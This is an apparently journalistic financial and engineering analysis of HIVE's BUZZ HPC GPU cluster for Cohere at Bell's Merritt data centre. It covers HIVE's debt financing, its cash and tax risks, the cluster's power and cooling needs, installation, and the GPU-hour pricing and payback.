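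HIVE spent $19.8 million to limit that cost through a "capped call", a contract under which banks pay HIVE cash if its share price rises above a set level. That level is usually the exchange price, and the payments to HIVE stop growing once the share price reaches $4.92. If the shares are worth $4.00 when holders exchange, the 44.8 million shares would be worth $179 million, or $64 million more than HIVE borrowed, and the banks would pay HIVE about that difference. At $6.00, the shares would be worth $154 million more than the loan, but the banks would pay only about $105 million, and existing owners would bear the other $48 million or so.

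The April notes raised $109.5 million after commissions and expenses. After HIVE paid for the capped call, $89.7 million remained, a little over half the price of the cluster. Even if HIVE had spent all of that on the racks, rather than just the part it mentioned in June, it would have been about $75 million short.

Within two weeks of the contract announcement, HIVE sold another $130 million of 0% notes, which mature on 1 July 2031 (HIVE Digital Technologies, *HIVE Announces Closing of Private Offering of $130 Million*, 2026). At the exchange price of $4.83, these notes could become another 26.9 million shares. A capped call costing $15.7 million protects against dilution up to a share price of about $8.53. Together the two issues raised $245 million, or about $200 million after expenses and capped calls.

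HIVE's share price later fell, and at the November price of $1.81 nobody would choose to pay $2.57 or $4.83 for a share. The price would have to rise 42% to reach $2.57 and more than double to reach $4.83. If it stays below both, the notes will not dilute shareholders, but HIVE will have to repay or refinance $245 million in 2031. The Cohere contract should have ended about a year earlier, so HIVE will need to have saved the fees or found another customer for the machines if either is to help with the repayment.

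### The October loan

On 27 October, four months after the contract, HIVE announced a loan for the Cohere cluster at Merritt in *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Secures Approximately $129 Million at 9.0% Fixed-Rate Financing* (2026). The loan does not cover the August contract's machines. The borrower is BUZZ Alpha Cloud, an indirect subsidiary of HIVE, and the lender is an unnamed institution. HIVE described the loan as 80% of cost, though $129 million is closer to 78% of the $165 million cost. The remaining $36 million comes from the exchangeable notes.

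BUZZ Alpha Cloud will repay the loan over three years from the contract's revenue. The loan amortises, so each payment covers interest and part of the original sum. There is no large final payment, and HIVE will own the GPUs outright at the end. This is safer than a loan that leaves a large balance to repay by selling three-year-old GPUs, because nobody knows what they will be worth, but it makes the payments during the contract much larger.

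HIVE has not published the payment schedule, but an example with 36 equal monthly payments gives a good idea of the burden. A rate of 9% a year is 0.75% a month, so:

monthly payment = $129 million × 0.0075 ÷ (1 − 1.0075⁻³⁶) ≈ $4.10 million

In the first month, $0.97 million of this would be interest and $3.13 million would reduce the debt. The interest shrinks as the balance falls.

| Year of loan | Payments | Interest | Debt repaid | Balance at year end |
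|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $49.2 million | $10.0 million | $39.2 million | $89.8 million |
| 2 | $49.2 million | $6.3 million | $42.9 million | $46.9 million |
| 3 | $49.2 million | $2.3 million | $46.9 million | $0 |

The total interest is about $18.7 million. Each payment would equal about 66% of the contract's monthly revenue, leaving roughly $2.15 million a month for Bell's rent, power, staff, repairs and all other costs.

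The loan requires a minimum debt-service coverage ratio, according to Sterling. This ratio is the cash left after running costs divided by the loan payments due. HIVE did not disclose the minimum, but lenders often ask for 1.2 or more. In the example, running costs of 20% of revenue would give a ratio of 1.22, and costs of 40% would give 0.91, too little to make the payments. BUZZ's existing business had a gross margin of about 40% in the year to March, according to HIVE Digital Technologies, which would be far too low to cover the payments in the example. But much of that business's demand came through a GPU marketplace, where machines can stand idle between customers. One customer paying for a whole cluster should leave a much higher margin.

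The lender's security is the GPUs, BUZZ Alpha Cloud's related assets and BUZZ HPC's shares in that subsidiary. BUZZ HPC also gave a "limited recourse" guarantee, which caps what the lender can claim from it. If the contract failed, the lender could take the machines and the company that owns them, but it would have little claim on the rest of BUZZ. It appears to have even less claim on HIVE's mining business. HIVE might still choose to cover missed payments, because otherwise it could lose the cluster and its $36 million.

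The loan is also indirect evidence about the contract. A lender that depends on one customer's fees will normally read the agreement closely, including who pays and how they can leave. It would be surprising if this lender had advanced $129 million against a contract that the customer could cancel at will. But 9% is a fairly high rate for a loan backed by equipment worth 28% more than the debt. The lender may have had doubts about the payer, the resale value of the GPUs, or the borrower's lack of a long record. The rate might have been lower if Bell were bound to pay in all circumstances, but doubts about the GPUs and the borrower could explain the 9% by themselves.

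The most immediate risk is probably that the loan and the contract, which both last three years, may not start at the same time. If repayments began three months before the customer's fees, BUZZ Alpha Cloud would need about $12.3 million from another source. Lenders often allow interest-only payments while a project is under construction, but HIVE has not disclosed an interest-only period.

### Can HIVE carry the rest?

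HIVE's ability to cover a delay depends mostly on bitcoin. HIVE mines bitcoin with specialised computers, which compete to add records to the bitcoin ledger and earn new bitcoins when they succeed. Mining brought in about 90% of revenue in each of the last two quarters. The table combines Sterling's figures for the June quarter with Basis Desk's for the September quarter. Basis Desk uses AI to write its articles, so its figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with each other, since 1,070 bitcoins at the reported average price of $71,003 come to $76 million.

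| | Quarter to June 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $79.1 million | $84.9 million |
| Mining revenue | $72.1 million | $76.0 million |
| High-performance computing revenue | $7.1 million | $8.8 million |
| Net loss | $142.9 million | $78.7 million |
| Large non-cash charge | $84.7 million (Swedish tax) | $31.2 million (mining machines) |
| Loss without that charge | $58.2 million | $47.5 million |

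HIVE mined 49% more bitcoins in the September quarter than a year earlier, but the average price fell from $114,382 to $71,003, so mining revenue dropped by 7.4%. Electricity cost $45.6 million, or 60% of mining revenue, which left about $30 million for all other costs. If the price of bitcoin had been 10% lower, HIVE would have lost another $7.6 million of revenue, a quarter of that remainder, without using any less power.

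HIVE's net losses overstate how close it is to running out of money because they include depreciation, a non-cash charge for the aging of equipment. Depreciation was $53.7 million in the June quarter, according to Mugglehead. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation, interest, tax and some other items, was $13.4 million. But depreciation is still a real cost for a miner, because old machines earn less and HIVE must eventually replace them. HIVE took the $31.2 million charge in September because its mining machines had become less valuable.

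The June quarter's $13.4 million is also only slightly more than the example loan's quarterly payments of $12.3 million. HIVE's existing businesses could therefore cover the payments for a while, but would have little left for anything else.

Cash is a better source of short-term support. HIVE had $208.0 million on 30 June, mainly because of the notes, and another $11.2 million in digital currencies. That was enough to buy the whole cluster, which probably explains how HIVE could order the machines before it had the loan. Paying in full would have left only $43 million. With the loan, HIVE has to contribute $36 million, about a sixth of its June cash.

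A tax dispute in Sweden could take a much larger share. Businesses can normally reclaim the value-added tax (VAT) they pay on purchases used to make taxable sales. The Swedish Tax Authority says HIVE's Swedish subsidiaries should not have reclaimed some of the VAT on their mining equipment, for periods starting in 2023. After losing in the Court of Appeal, HIVE set aside $84.7 million in its June-quarter accounts, though it still disputes the assessments. The charge is non-cash because HIVE had not yet paid the money. Paying in full would take 41% of its June cash, more than twice its own contribution to the Cohere cluster.

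HIVE also has other plans to pay for. It expects to spend up to $493 million over 36 months on land, GPUs and data centres for high-performance computing, and had spent $145.3 million of that by its November filing, according to Basis Desk. The remaining $348 million probably includes much of the spending at Merritt. The October loan and the August customer's deposit together cover at most $164 million of it, so about $184 million would have to come from cash, earnings or new financing. HIVE could also borrow against the August machines, or slow its spending, since $493 million is an upper limit.

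HIVE can probably afford its share of the Cohere cluster. It is much less certain that the company can also pay for the August purchase and the Swedish tax bill, and withstand a long period of low bitcoin prices, without raising more money.

### The share price

HIVE's shares rose about 12% from roughly $3.97 on the day it announced the contract, according to Parameter, which described the news as a "dual announcement". The contract may therefore not have caused the whole rise. A week later, when HIVE set the terms of its second notes, the price had fallen to $3.79. Sales of exchangeable notes often push a share price down, because some buyers sell the shares at the same time to reduce their risk. By 9 November the price was 54% below its level before the announcement. Bitcoin's fall and the Swedish tax charge are plausible reasons, so the decline is weak evidence of what investors thought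 of the contract.

### Signs of trouble

Repeated share issues are the easiest warning sign to check, and HIVE is already making them. It had 237.7 million shares in issue in November 2025 (*Hive to release Q2 fiscal 2026 results Nov. 14*), 250.9 million in February 2026 (*Hive's Buzz signs $30M (U.S.) in AI cloud contracts*) and 267.4 million in early June, a rise of 12.5% since November. HIVE sells many of these shares through an "at-the-market" programme, which issues new stock gradually at the current price. In the June quarter it sold 9.9 million shares this way for $31.1 million, or about $3.16 each.

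Issuing shares to buy equipment that earns a good return can leave existing owners better off. Issuing them to cover power bills or loan payments is more worrying, especially when the share price is low. To raise another $31.1 million at $1.81 a share, HIVE would have to sell 17 million shares, 74% more than it sold in the June quarter.

HIVE's bitcoin holdings are also worth checking, because a miner can sell saved coins when cash is short. In June it held $11.2 million of digital currencies, enough to buy about 160 bitcoins at the next quarter's average price, compared with the 481 bitcoins it held in December. It therefore has little left to sell beyond what it mines each month.

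Short-term debt is dangerous when a company uses it to buy machines that take years to earn back their cost, because the lender may refuse to renew it. Neither the notes nor the October loan has this problem. HIVE's future accounts will probably still list part of the loan as a current liability, meaning that it falls due within a year. In the repayment example, that part would be about $39 million at the start, which would be normal. If the whole remaining balance moved into current liabilities early in the term, BUZZ might have broken a loan condition, such as the coverage ratio, and given the lender the right to demand repayment. A new short-term loan to cover the $36 million contribution would also be a bad sign.

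Late payments for equipment are harder to see from outside. Possible signs are a sharp rise in what a company owes its suppliers, or a delivery delay with no clear technical reason. HIVE said in June that it "has procured" the GPUs, which evidently meant it had ordered them, because in October it expected delivery only towards the end of the year. That date still fitted the original plan. HIVE published its last results for a December quarter in February, so the next December-quarter results should be out by about February 2027. They should show whether BUZZ has drawn the loan and how much it still owes for the machines.

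## Installing and commissioning the cluster at Merritt

HIVE has ordered the racks and arranged the money, but it earns nothing until the machines work in the Merritt data centre. Bell leases the building from TrueNorth Sustainable Infrastructure under a deal completed on 25 April 2025, according to Miller Thomson's *TrueNorth Sustainable Infrastructure Inc. leases data centre to Bell Canada in Merritt*. Because BUZZ is in turn Bell's tenant, a major change to the building could need TrueNorth's agreement as well as Bell's.

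### The site

The data centre stands on five acres beside Merritt's municipal airport and runs on hydroelectric power. Data Center Map's *Bell AI Fabric Merrit* gives its capacity as 7 megawatts. Bell's *Building Canada's AI economy* now describes a larger site, with "two phases of 6.5 MW", and places the Cohere cluster in the second phase.

The building opened later than planned. Bell intended to open it by the end of 2025, according to Green Street News' *Bell Canada plans to create a national data-centre network*. On 25 March 2026, Bell (2026) still expected it to come online "in the coming weeks". Bell does not appear to have published the opening date. By 17 August, HIVE's chief executive, Aydin Kilic, was calling the data centre ready, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He had recently toured it with one of HIVE's prospective lenders.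 But he did not say whether both phases were ready, and if Cohere's racks belong in the second, opening the first would not help Cohere much.

Merritt's 13 megawatts are about 3% of the nearly 400 megawatts that Bell counts as committed capacity for Bell AI Fabric. Bell originally planned about 500 megawatts across six sites, all in British Columbia. Its committed capacity is now spread over three provinces, and it wants at least 800 megawatts in total. Most of the committed capacity is a 300-megawatt campus near Regina, Saskatchewan. Bell also has 7 megawatts at Mission Flats in Kamloops, which opened first, and plans 26 at Thompson Rivers University, also in Kamloops, and 14 at a former protein-processing plant near Winnipeg.

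### How much power the cluster needs

At 120 kilowatts each, the 32 racks draw 3.84 megawatts. Nvidia's parts list for a cluster of this size has 260 network switches, and a switch of this type draws up to about 1.7 kilowatts. The table adds an assumed figure for storage and control servers.

| Part of the load | Estimated power |
|---|---|
| 32 racks | 3.84 MW |
| 260 network switches | 0.44 MW |
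| Storage and control servers (assumed) | 0.15 MW |
| All computing equipment | 4.4 MW |
| Cooling and electrical losses, at 10% to 30% | 0.4 to 1.3 MW |
| Whole cluster | 4.9 to 5.8 MW |

The 4.4 megawatts is a little below the 4.8 that Nvidia's standard design allows, which leaves some room for short peaks. Engineers measure a building's power overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. BUZZ secured 6.5 megawatts gross for 5 megawatts of equipment, a ratio of 1.3. The 6.5 megawatts has to be enough for the hottest day of the year, so the average PUE should be lower. Kilic promised an "ultra-low PUE" at Merritt but gave no number.

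If the cluster drew 5 megawatts all year, it would use about 44 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much as 4,000 homes in British Columbia. Actual use will probably be lower because GPUs draw less power when they have less work.

### Why the racks need liquid cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Many conventional data centre racks draw 10 to 20 kilowatts, and fans can remove that heat by blowing cool air through the rack. A GB200 rack produces at least six times as much heat in a cabinet of about the same width.

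The volume of air or water needed depends on how much heat each can hold. If the air warms by 15°C on its way through, a cubic metre carries away about 18 kilojoules, so:

120 kilowatts ÷ 18 kilojoules per cubic metre ≈ 6.7 cubic metres of air a second

Cooling a single rack with air would take a steady wind of about 18 kilometres an hour through its front, and the air would still have trouble reaching the hottest chips. For the same rise in temperature, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air, so 1.9 litres of water a second would be enough.

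In a liquid-cooled rack, a coolant distribution unit pumps coolant through metal plates that sit on the GPUs and CPUs. The warm coolant returns to the unit, where a heat exchanger transfers its heat to a separate building loop without mixing the two liquids. The building loop then carries the heat to coolers outdoors. The building must provide the pipes, clean coolant at the right pressure, leak detectors and backup power for the pumps. If the pumps stop, the chips must slow down or shut off within seconds. The floor must also support racks that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each.

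The racks also need ordinary air conditioning for the parts without cold plates. If those parts give off 15% of the heat, the air conditioning has to remove about 18 kilowatts per rack, or nearly 0.6 megawatts from all 32.

Merritt will have closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid. Bell says its closed-loop systems protect local water, though it gives no figure for water use at Merritt. The indoor loop loses very little liquid, so total water use depends mostly on whether the outdoor coolers evaporate water, as some do in hot weather.

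Merritt has cold winters and hot summers, and BUZZ expects to start the cluster in winter, when outdoor coolers shed heat most easily. Engineers can run the system at full load in January without learning whether it can handle a heatwave. The first real test of the cooling will probably come in July 2027, well after the customer has begun paying.

### Electricity rules and local concerns

BC Hydro, the provincially owned utility, supplies Merritt's electricity. In October 2025 the provincial government introduced legislation to permanently ban new BC Hydro connections for cryptocurrency mining and to make AI and data centre projects compete for power. It set initial limits of 300 megawatts for AI and 100 megawatts for other data centres every two years. The government argued that mines, factories and similar industries would create more jobs and revenue for the province with the same electricity.

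These rules concern new connections. TrueNorth had leased the Merritt building to Bell six months earlier, so the first phase probably had its power already. Power for the second phase is less certain, because early descriptions listed only 7 megawatts for the whole site, and Bell has not explained when it obtained the rest. HIVE's mining business should not be a problem at Merritt, since the contract is for AI computing, but BUZZ could not fall back on mining there if that required a new connection.

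The rules could also limit Bell's growth in the province. Bell's original plan included two sites totalling more than 400 megawatts, which exceeds the province's two-year allowance for AI and data centres. Bell's largest committed site is now in Saskatchewan. The rules may have influenced that choice, though Bell has not said so.

There is no well-documented local campaign against the Merritt building. Bell has also considered a much larger data centre in the Upper Nicola Indian Band area, which is a more sensitive proposal. Q101's *Bell newest data centre in Merritt, anchoring new Bell AI Fabric partnership* mentions it. Bell has published a discussion with the band's chief, Daniel Manuel, about how such a project could fit with Indigenous stewardship and community consensus. Because Bell chose to publish it, the discussion is weak evidence of what residents in general think, but it does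 suggest that Bell expects to need the community's consent for a large site.

### From delivery to the first bill

Hypertec and BUZZ have not published their installation plan. The table follows the usual order of work for a cluster of this kind.

| Step | Usual fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Late, missing or damaged parts | Serial numbers don't match the order, or shock sensors on the crates have tripped |
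| Placement | Pipes or power connections in the wrong place | Racks wait in the loading area while builders make changes |
| Coolant and power | Leaks, trapped air, dirt or wrong wiring | Pressure falls, one tray runs hot or a breaker trips |
| Network cabling | Dirty, damaged or misplaced connectors | Links drop out or produce many errors |
| Burn-in | Weak chips or memory that fail early | Machines crash or record memory errors under load |
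| Performance tests | One slow part delays the others | Every machine looks healthy, but the cluster misses its target speed |
| Acceptance | Disagreement over what counts as a pass | The parties repeat tests or accept only some racks |
| First bill | Disagreement over the start date or quantity | Revenue starts late, or unpaid invoices build up |

Coolant faults are probably the most troublesome early faults. Dirt can block the narrow channels in a cold plate and an air bubble can reduce the flow, so engineers flush and filter the pipes before connecting any racks. A leak can also destroy equipment that worked at the factory. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's suppliers had dealt with leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips in the first GB200 racks. BUZZ's racks come from a more mature production line, which is an advantage of buying the older system.

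Cabling is simple, but it takes longer than one might expect. The network has three levels of switches, and each level needs about 2,304 links, for a total of about 6,900, though one cable can carry more than one link. If 1% of the links were faulty at first, technicians would have to find and fix about 70. Links that fail completely are easy to find, but a link that works while repeatedly resending damaged data is harder to find, because the only symptom may be that a large job runs slowly.

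During burn-in, engineers run every machine at full load for several days. Electronic parts tend to fail either soon after installation or years later, so this is meant to expose the early failures before a customer depends on the machines. Performance tests then measure the cluster as a whole. In a typical test, all the GPUs exchange and add up large sets of numbers, as they do constantly in training. Since no GPU can continue until the slowest has finished, one bad link or overheated chip can slow all 2,304.

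Even after these tests, faults will be routine. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The company traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If the same rate held at Merritt, a job on the whole cluster would stop about once a day:

419 interruptions ÷ 54 days × 2,304 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.1 a day

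In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Kokolis and colleagues, also at Meta, found a similar range on two older research clusters. One had 6.5 failures per thousand days of server operation and the other about 2.3. For 288 eight-GPU servers, holding 2,304 GPUs, those rates give 0.7 to 1.9 failures a day. Neither of Meta's studies covers GB200 racks, whose liquid cooling and denser connections could make them more or less reliable, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

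If faults arrive at random and average 1.1 a day, one job has about a 0.05% chance of running on every GPU for a week without interruption. If the contract's acceptance test required this, BUZZ would have almost no chance of being paid, even if the cluster were sound. A better test would set a minimum speed, a minimum share of working machines and a maximum repair time. Meta still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training, because its software restarted most jobs automatically from saved checkpoints.

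Fast repairs need spare parts and trained people nearby. Merritt is about three hours by road from Vancouver, and floods in November 2021 closed the main highway between them for around five weeks. A replacement tray stored in Merritt is therefore more useful than one in a Vancouver warehouse. Neither Bell nor BUZZ has disclosed how many spares or technicians it will keep on site.

### The schedule

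In June, HIVE expected the cluster to start between late 2026 and early 2027. On the August call, Kilic said that both the Cohere cluster and BUZZ's second Merritt cluster would "get delivered and deployed in Q4 of this year". HIVE's fiscal fourth quarter runs from January to March, but Kilic evidently meant October to December 2026, because the same presentation described the increase in revenue as three to four months away.

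The October loan announcement put delivery towards the end of the year, which left little time to install and test the racks before January. Basis Desk's account of HIVE's November results covers spending on high-performance computing but doesn't mention any delivery at Merritt. As of early December 2026, there was no public notice that the racks had arrived, that the cluster was running or that the customer had accepted it.

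Installing and testing 32 racks could take four to eight weeks if the building is ready. If the racks arrived in mid-December, acceptance would come between mid-January and mid-February 2027. That would miss the target set in August but meet the one set in June. Delivery in February would make an early 2027 start much harder. Each week of delay defers about $1.4 million of revenue.

BUZZ's revenue will be the clearest sign that the Cohere cluster has started. A smaller cluster of 504 GPUs went online at Bell's Winnipeg facility in May, and BUZZ's quarterly revenue rose from about $5 million to $7.1 million. The Cohere cluster should add nearly $19 million in a full quarter, more than twice what BUZZ earned in the quarter to September. One month of full payments would add about $6 million. If BUZZ reports only about $9 million for the December quarter, the Cohere cluster was almost certainly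 not earning its full fee by the end of the year.

The Winnipeg cluster also shows that Bell and BUZZ can bring a project into service together. But the Merritt cluster has more than four times as many GPUs, so that experience will be only partly applicable.

### Two clusters in one building

BUZZ's August contract adds 28 racks of the newer GB300, or 2,016 GPUs, at Merritt. Kilic once gave the number of GPUs as 2,088, which is exactly one rack more. The extra rack might be a spare, or the figure might be a mistake.

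The two clusters cannot share the 5 megawatts that BUZZ secured for equipment in March. Nvidia's standard design allows 150 kilowatts per rack, including the network. With another 200 watts for each of their more powerful GPUs, the GB300 racks would need about 4.6 megawatts, and the two clusters together about 9.4 megawatts. If each of Bell's two phases can supply 5 megawatts to computers, both clusters fit, with little to spare.

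BUZZ therefore needs nearly all of both phases. Its March agreement covers only one phase's worth of power, with an option on more that "may become available over time". TheEnergyMag's *Bell and HIVE Launch Merritt AI Facility, Formalizing 16.6 MW Canadian Expansion* suggests the two companies plan more capacity, but the 16.6 MW includes other sites. HIVE must have expected enough power when it signed the second contract, and Kilic said Merritt would house both clusters. It would still be useful to know whether BUZZ has taken up the option and when the second phase was finished.

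Competition for staff is more likely, because BUZZ's engineers have to supervise and test both clusters while Bell's staff connect power and coolant for 60 racks in about the same weeks. Kilic also hoped to install another 500 GPUs in Quebec by the end of the year. However, Hypertec is supplying the Cohere cluster and Lenovo the GB300 one, so each manufacturer can bring its own installers. The clusters also have separate networks, so a fault in one should not stop the other.

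If both deliveries arrive together, BUZZ may have to choose which customer to serve first. The August customer may have more leverage because of its deposit and five-year term. But Cohere's contract came first, and a loan depends on its fees. It also brings in slightly more each month, which gives BUZZ a good reason not to delay Cohere's cluster.

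## Working out the price and the return

The Cohere contract should bring BUZZ about $75 million in a full year. Converting the contract into GPU-hours makes it easier to judge whether that is a good price and whether it covers the cost of the machines. A GPU-hour is one GPU available for one hour, and cloud companies usually quote prices per GPU-hour.

### The price of a GPU-hour

Three years contain 26,280 hours, so 2,304 GPUs provide about 60.5 million GPU-hours. HIVE's two totals give two average prices:

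$220 million ÷ 60.5 million GPU-hours ≈ $3.63 an hour

$225 million ÷ 60.5 million GPU-hours ≈ $3.72 an hour

Connectivity and storage account for the difference between the two prices, about $0.08 per GPU-hour. The lower price is therefore better for comparing the contract with other GPU rentals, and the higher one for working out what BUZZ earns. HIVE hasn't said whether either price includes technical support or managed software, which can add a good deal to the price of a bare machine.

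Both averages assume that the customer pays for every GPU in every hour of the three years, including idle hours. If Cohere kept the cluster busy 70% of the time, each hour of use would cost about $5.31 per GPU. Refunds for downtime would lower the average price BUZZ receives.

### How the price compares

BUZZ signed two other large GPU contracts in 2026, and the same method works for both. The February contract covers a two-year rental of 504 B200 GPUs in Bell's Winnipeg data centre. The August contract is for the GB300 cluster at Merritt.

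| Contract | GPUs | Term | Value | Average price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 504 B200 | 2 years | $30 million | $3.40 |
| June 2026, for Cohere | 2,304 GB200 | 3 years | $220 million to $225 million | $3.63 to $3.72 |
| August 2026 | 2,016 GB300 | 5 years | $350 million | $3.96 |

Customers who commit for longer usually pay less per hour, so $3.96 an hour for five years looks like a good price for BUZZ. But the GB300 cluster also costs more to buy. The Block's *Bitcoin miner HIVE inks five-year $350 million AI cloud contract* (2026) puts the cost at about $185 million, which The Energy Mag says includes warranties. For each dollar of hardware, the August contract will bring in about $0.38 a year, compared with about $0.45 for the Cohere contract. The August contract makes up for the lower annual revenue by lasting two years longer.

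The August price depends on the number of GPUs, which is almost certainly 2,016. On HIVE Digital Technologies' earnings call of 17 August, Kilic said 2,088 in his prepared remarks but 2,016 when he answered a question about the cost. HIVE's announcement that day also gave 2,016. The fleet total supports the lower number too. HIVE counted about 7,800 active and contracted GPUs before the August contract, and Kilic gave a new total of 9,800 on the call. Adding 2,016 to the old total gives 9,816, while adding 2,088 gives 9,888, which HIVE would more naturally have rounded to 9,900. With 2,088 GPUs, the price would be $3.83 an hour, which wouldn't change the comparison much.

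The February price is less certain. In the transcript, Kilic says that BUZZ rented out the 504 GPUs at "$290 an hour", which must mean $2.90. At that rate the cluster would earn $25.6 million over two years, $4.4 million less than the $30 million contract value. The $2.90 may cover only the GPU, while the $30 million also includes storage, networking or support. The $30 million may also cover more than one agreement, since the headline on the February announcement referred to "contracts".

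HIVE's annualized revenue fits the larger figure slightly better. BUZZ was earning about $20 million a year before the Winnipeg cluster started and about $35 million afterwards. That extra $15 million a year matches $30 million over two years, though other parts of the business may have grown too. $2.90 is a reasonable figure for the bare GPU and $3.40 for everything BUZZ earns from the contract, but HIVE has not confirmed that split.

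On that basis, the Cohere contract's $3.63 for GPU computing is 25% higher than the $2.90 for the B200s. A premium is not surprising, because linked, liquid-cooled racks cost more to build than ordinary servers. GPU prices in general may also have risen between February and June.

Kilic gave some evidence that rental prices were rising. He said that IREN, another bitcoin miner that now rents out GPUs, had filled a large B200 deployment at $2.20 an hour six to nine months before BUZZ got $2.90. That would be a 32% increase for the same chip, but the two deals may have differed in size, length and service. HIVE also hoped to add 500 B300 GPUs in Quebec that would earn $20 million a year, or about $4.57 an hour per GPU. This is weaker evidence than a signed contract because it was a target and the $20 million was a round number.

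At the low end of the market, BUZZ rents out its old A-series GPUs, from a generation Nvidia introduced in 2020, for $0.40 an hour. All of these market prices come from Kilic, who had an interest in showing investors that demand was strong. Still, they suggest that Cohere's capacity was not unusually cheap for mid-2026. An unusually cheap price would have made the return much harder to defend.

### Do three years pay for the machines?

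Kilic expected the August contract to have an EBITDA margin of 75% to 80%, which is the share of revenue left after running costs. HIVE gave no such figure for the Cohere contract, but the margin could be similar because the two clusters will use about the same amount of power in the same building. The estimate still needs a separate check, since BUZZ's existing computing business had a gross margin of only about 44% in the June quarter.

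The largest running cost is probably Bell's charge for space and cooling. Kilic called the rate "very attractive" and below market, but did not disclose it. He valued similar space at HIVE's Boden site at about $150 a month per kilowatt of computing equipment. At that rate, 5 megawatts would cost $9 million a year. Tenants of large data centres usually pay for electricity separately, and at an assumed $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, the cluster's electricity would cost about $3 million a year.

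BUZZ must also pay for staff, spare parts, software, insurance and internet connections. Allowing $5 million a year for these would bring total costs to $17 million, or 23% of revenue, and leave a margin of 77%, within the range Kilic gave for August. If Bell charges less than $150, BUZZ could spend more on other costs and keep the same margin.

The next table uses these running costs, the $165 million purchase price and the $18.7 million of interest from the example loan.

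| Item | Three-year total | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $225.0 million | $3.72 |
| Space and cooling from Bell (assumed) | −$27.0 million | −$0.45 |
| Electricity (assumed) | −$9.0 million | −$0.15 |
| Staff, repairs and other costs (assumed) | −$15.0 million | −$0.25 |
| Cash left after running costs | $174.0 million | $2.87 |
| Purchase of the cluster | −$165.0 million | −$2.73 |
| Interest | −$18.7 million | −$0.31 |
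| Result before tax | −$9.7 million | −$0.16 |

In this example, BUZZ recovers the purchase price after about 34 months. Recovering the interest as well takes 38 months, about two months longer than the contract lasts. Without the loan, the three years of payments would return about 3.5% a year on $165 million, well below the 9% that BUZZ pays to borrow. Any profit therefore has to come from what BUZZ does with the machines after the contract ends.

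HIVE does not have to earn very much from the GPUs after the contract ends. It is putting in $36 million of its own money, and in the example it gets $26.3 million back during the contract, after paying the lender. It then owns 2,304 GPUs with no debt on them. HIVE is in effect paying $9.7 million for a three-year-old cluster, or about $4,200 per GPU, which is roughly 6% of what each GPU cost new.

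Breaking even would still be a poor reward for the risk. To earn 15% a year on its $36 million, HIVE would need the used machines to be worth about $22 million at the end of the contract. This is 13% to 14% of the purchase price, or about $9,700 per GPU.

The five-year contract is safer because BUZZ would recover the purchase price in about three and a half years without needing to find another customer. With the same running costs of $17 million a year, the August cluster would produce $265 million of cash before interest, $80 million more than it cost. Kilic rounded in HIVE's favour when he told investors that the payback would take about three years and that the contract would return 1.6 times the cost of the GPUs. At a margin of 75% to 80%, the payback is 3.3 to 3.5 years and the return is 1.4 to 1.5 times.

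HIVE probably had reasons for accepting a shorter contract in June. The Cohere deal gave BUZZ its first cluster of this size, which may have helped it win the August customer. A three-year term also lets BUZZ charge more from 2030 if GPUs remain scarce, but it leaves BUZZ with the risk of falling prices, which the customer would have carried in a longer contract.

### Delays, faults and the fourth year

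The example assumes an on-time start, no refunds and no earnings from the machines after three years. Changing those assumptions affects the result more than small adjustments to the price. The table below shows the total result before tax, in millions of dollars. The fourth-year prices apply to every GPU for the whole year, and running costs stay at $17 million.

| What happens during the contract | No income after year 3 | Year 4 at $1.00 an hour | Year 4 at $2.00 | Year 4 at $3.00 |
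|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start on time, no refunds | −10 | −7 | +14 | +34 |
| Start 3 months late, full 3 years of fees | −15 | −12 | +9 | +29 |
| Start 3 months late, fixed end date | −28 | −25 | −5 | +15 |
| Start on time, 5% of fees refunded | −21 | −18 | +2 | +23 |
| Start 3 months late, fixed end date, 5% of fees refunded | −39 | −36 | −15 | +5 |

The delay is costly under a fixed end date because BUZZ loses $18.75 million of fees while still paying for the building and the loan. If the three years start only when service does, the same delay costs about $5 million, mostly in extra interest and rent. The contract's definition of its term therefore makes a difference of more than $13 million to BUZZ in this case.

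Refunds of 5% are a severe assumption, though possible in a difficult first year. They would cost BUZZ $11.25 million over the contract, more than the shortfall in the original example. Refunds of 1% would cost $2.25 million.

Assuming the cluster starts on time and there are no refunds, BUZZ would break even after four years by renting it out at about $1.32 an hour, 64% less than Cohere's price. At $0.84 an hour, the rent would just cover the running costs. Below that, BUZZ would do better to switch the machines off or sell them, if it could also stop paying Bell for the space.

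Finding enough customers matters as much as the price. At $2.00 an hour with only 70% of the GPUs rented, the result after four years falls from $14 million to about $2 million. BUZZ might have to accept this for a time if it rented the cluster to many small customers.

Each extra $1 million a year in running costs would also take $3 million off the result of the contract over three years. If running costs were 40% of revenue, BUZZ would be $49 million short after three years, and even a fourth year at $3.00 would not recover all of that. The margin Kilic gave for the August contract is therefore one of the most important numbers to check once the cluster is running.

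### How long a GPU keeps its value

A GPU can work for many years, but it stops being worth running when newer chips do the same work much more cheaply. Accountants therefore depreciate it, spreading the purchase price over the years the company expects to use it.

Kilic said in August that HIVE depreciates its GPUs over four years. BitcoinMiningStock's *HIVE Digital Technologies Ltd. Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call* gives three years for the period to March 2026. HIVE may have changed its estimate, or the page's automated summary may be wrong. Depreciation on the Cohere cluster would be about $41 million a year over four years, or $55 million a year over three. With $17 million of running costs and $10 million of interest, the contract would show a first-year profit of about $7 million under the four-year schedule and a loss of $7 million under the three-year one, though BUZZ would have the same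 cash in both cases.

The four-year schedule also values the cluster at $41 million in HIVE's accounts when the contract ends, or about $17,900 per GPU. To earn that back in one more year, BUZZ would have to rent out every GPU at about $2.89 an hour. If the machines worked for two more years, $1.86 would be enough. Otherwise HIVE might have to write down their value, as it did with $31.2 million of mining machines in September.

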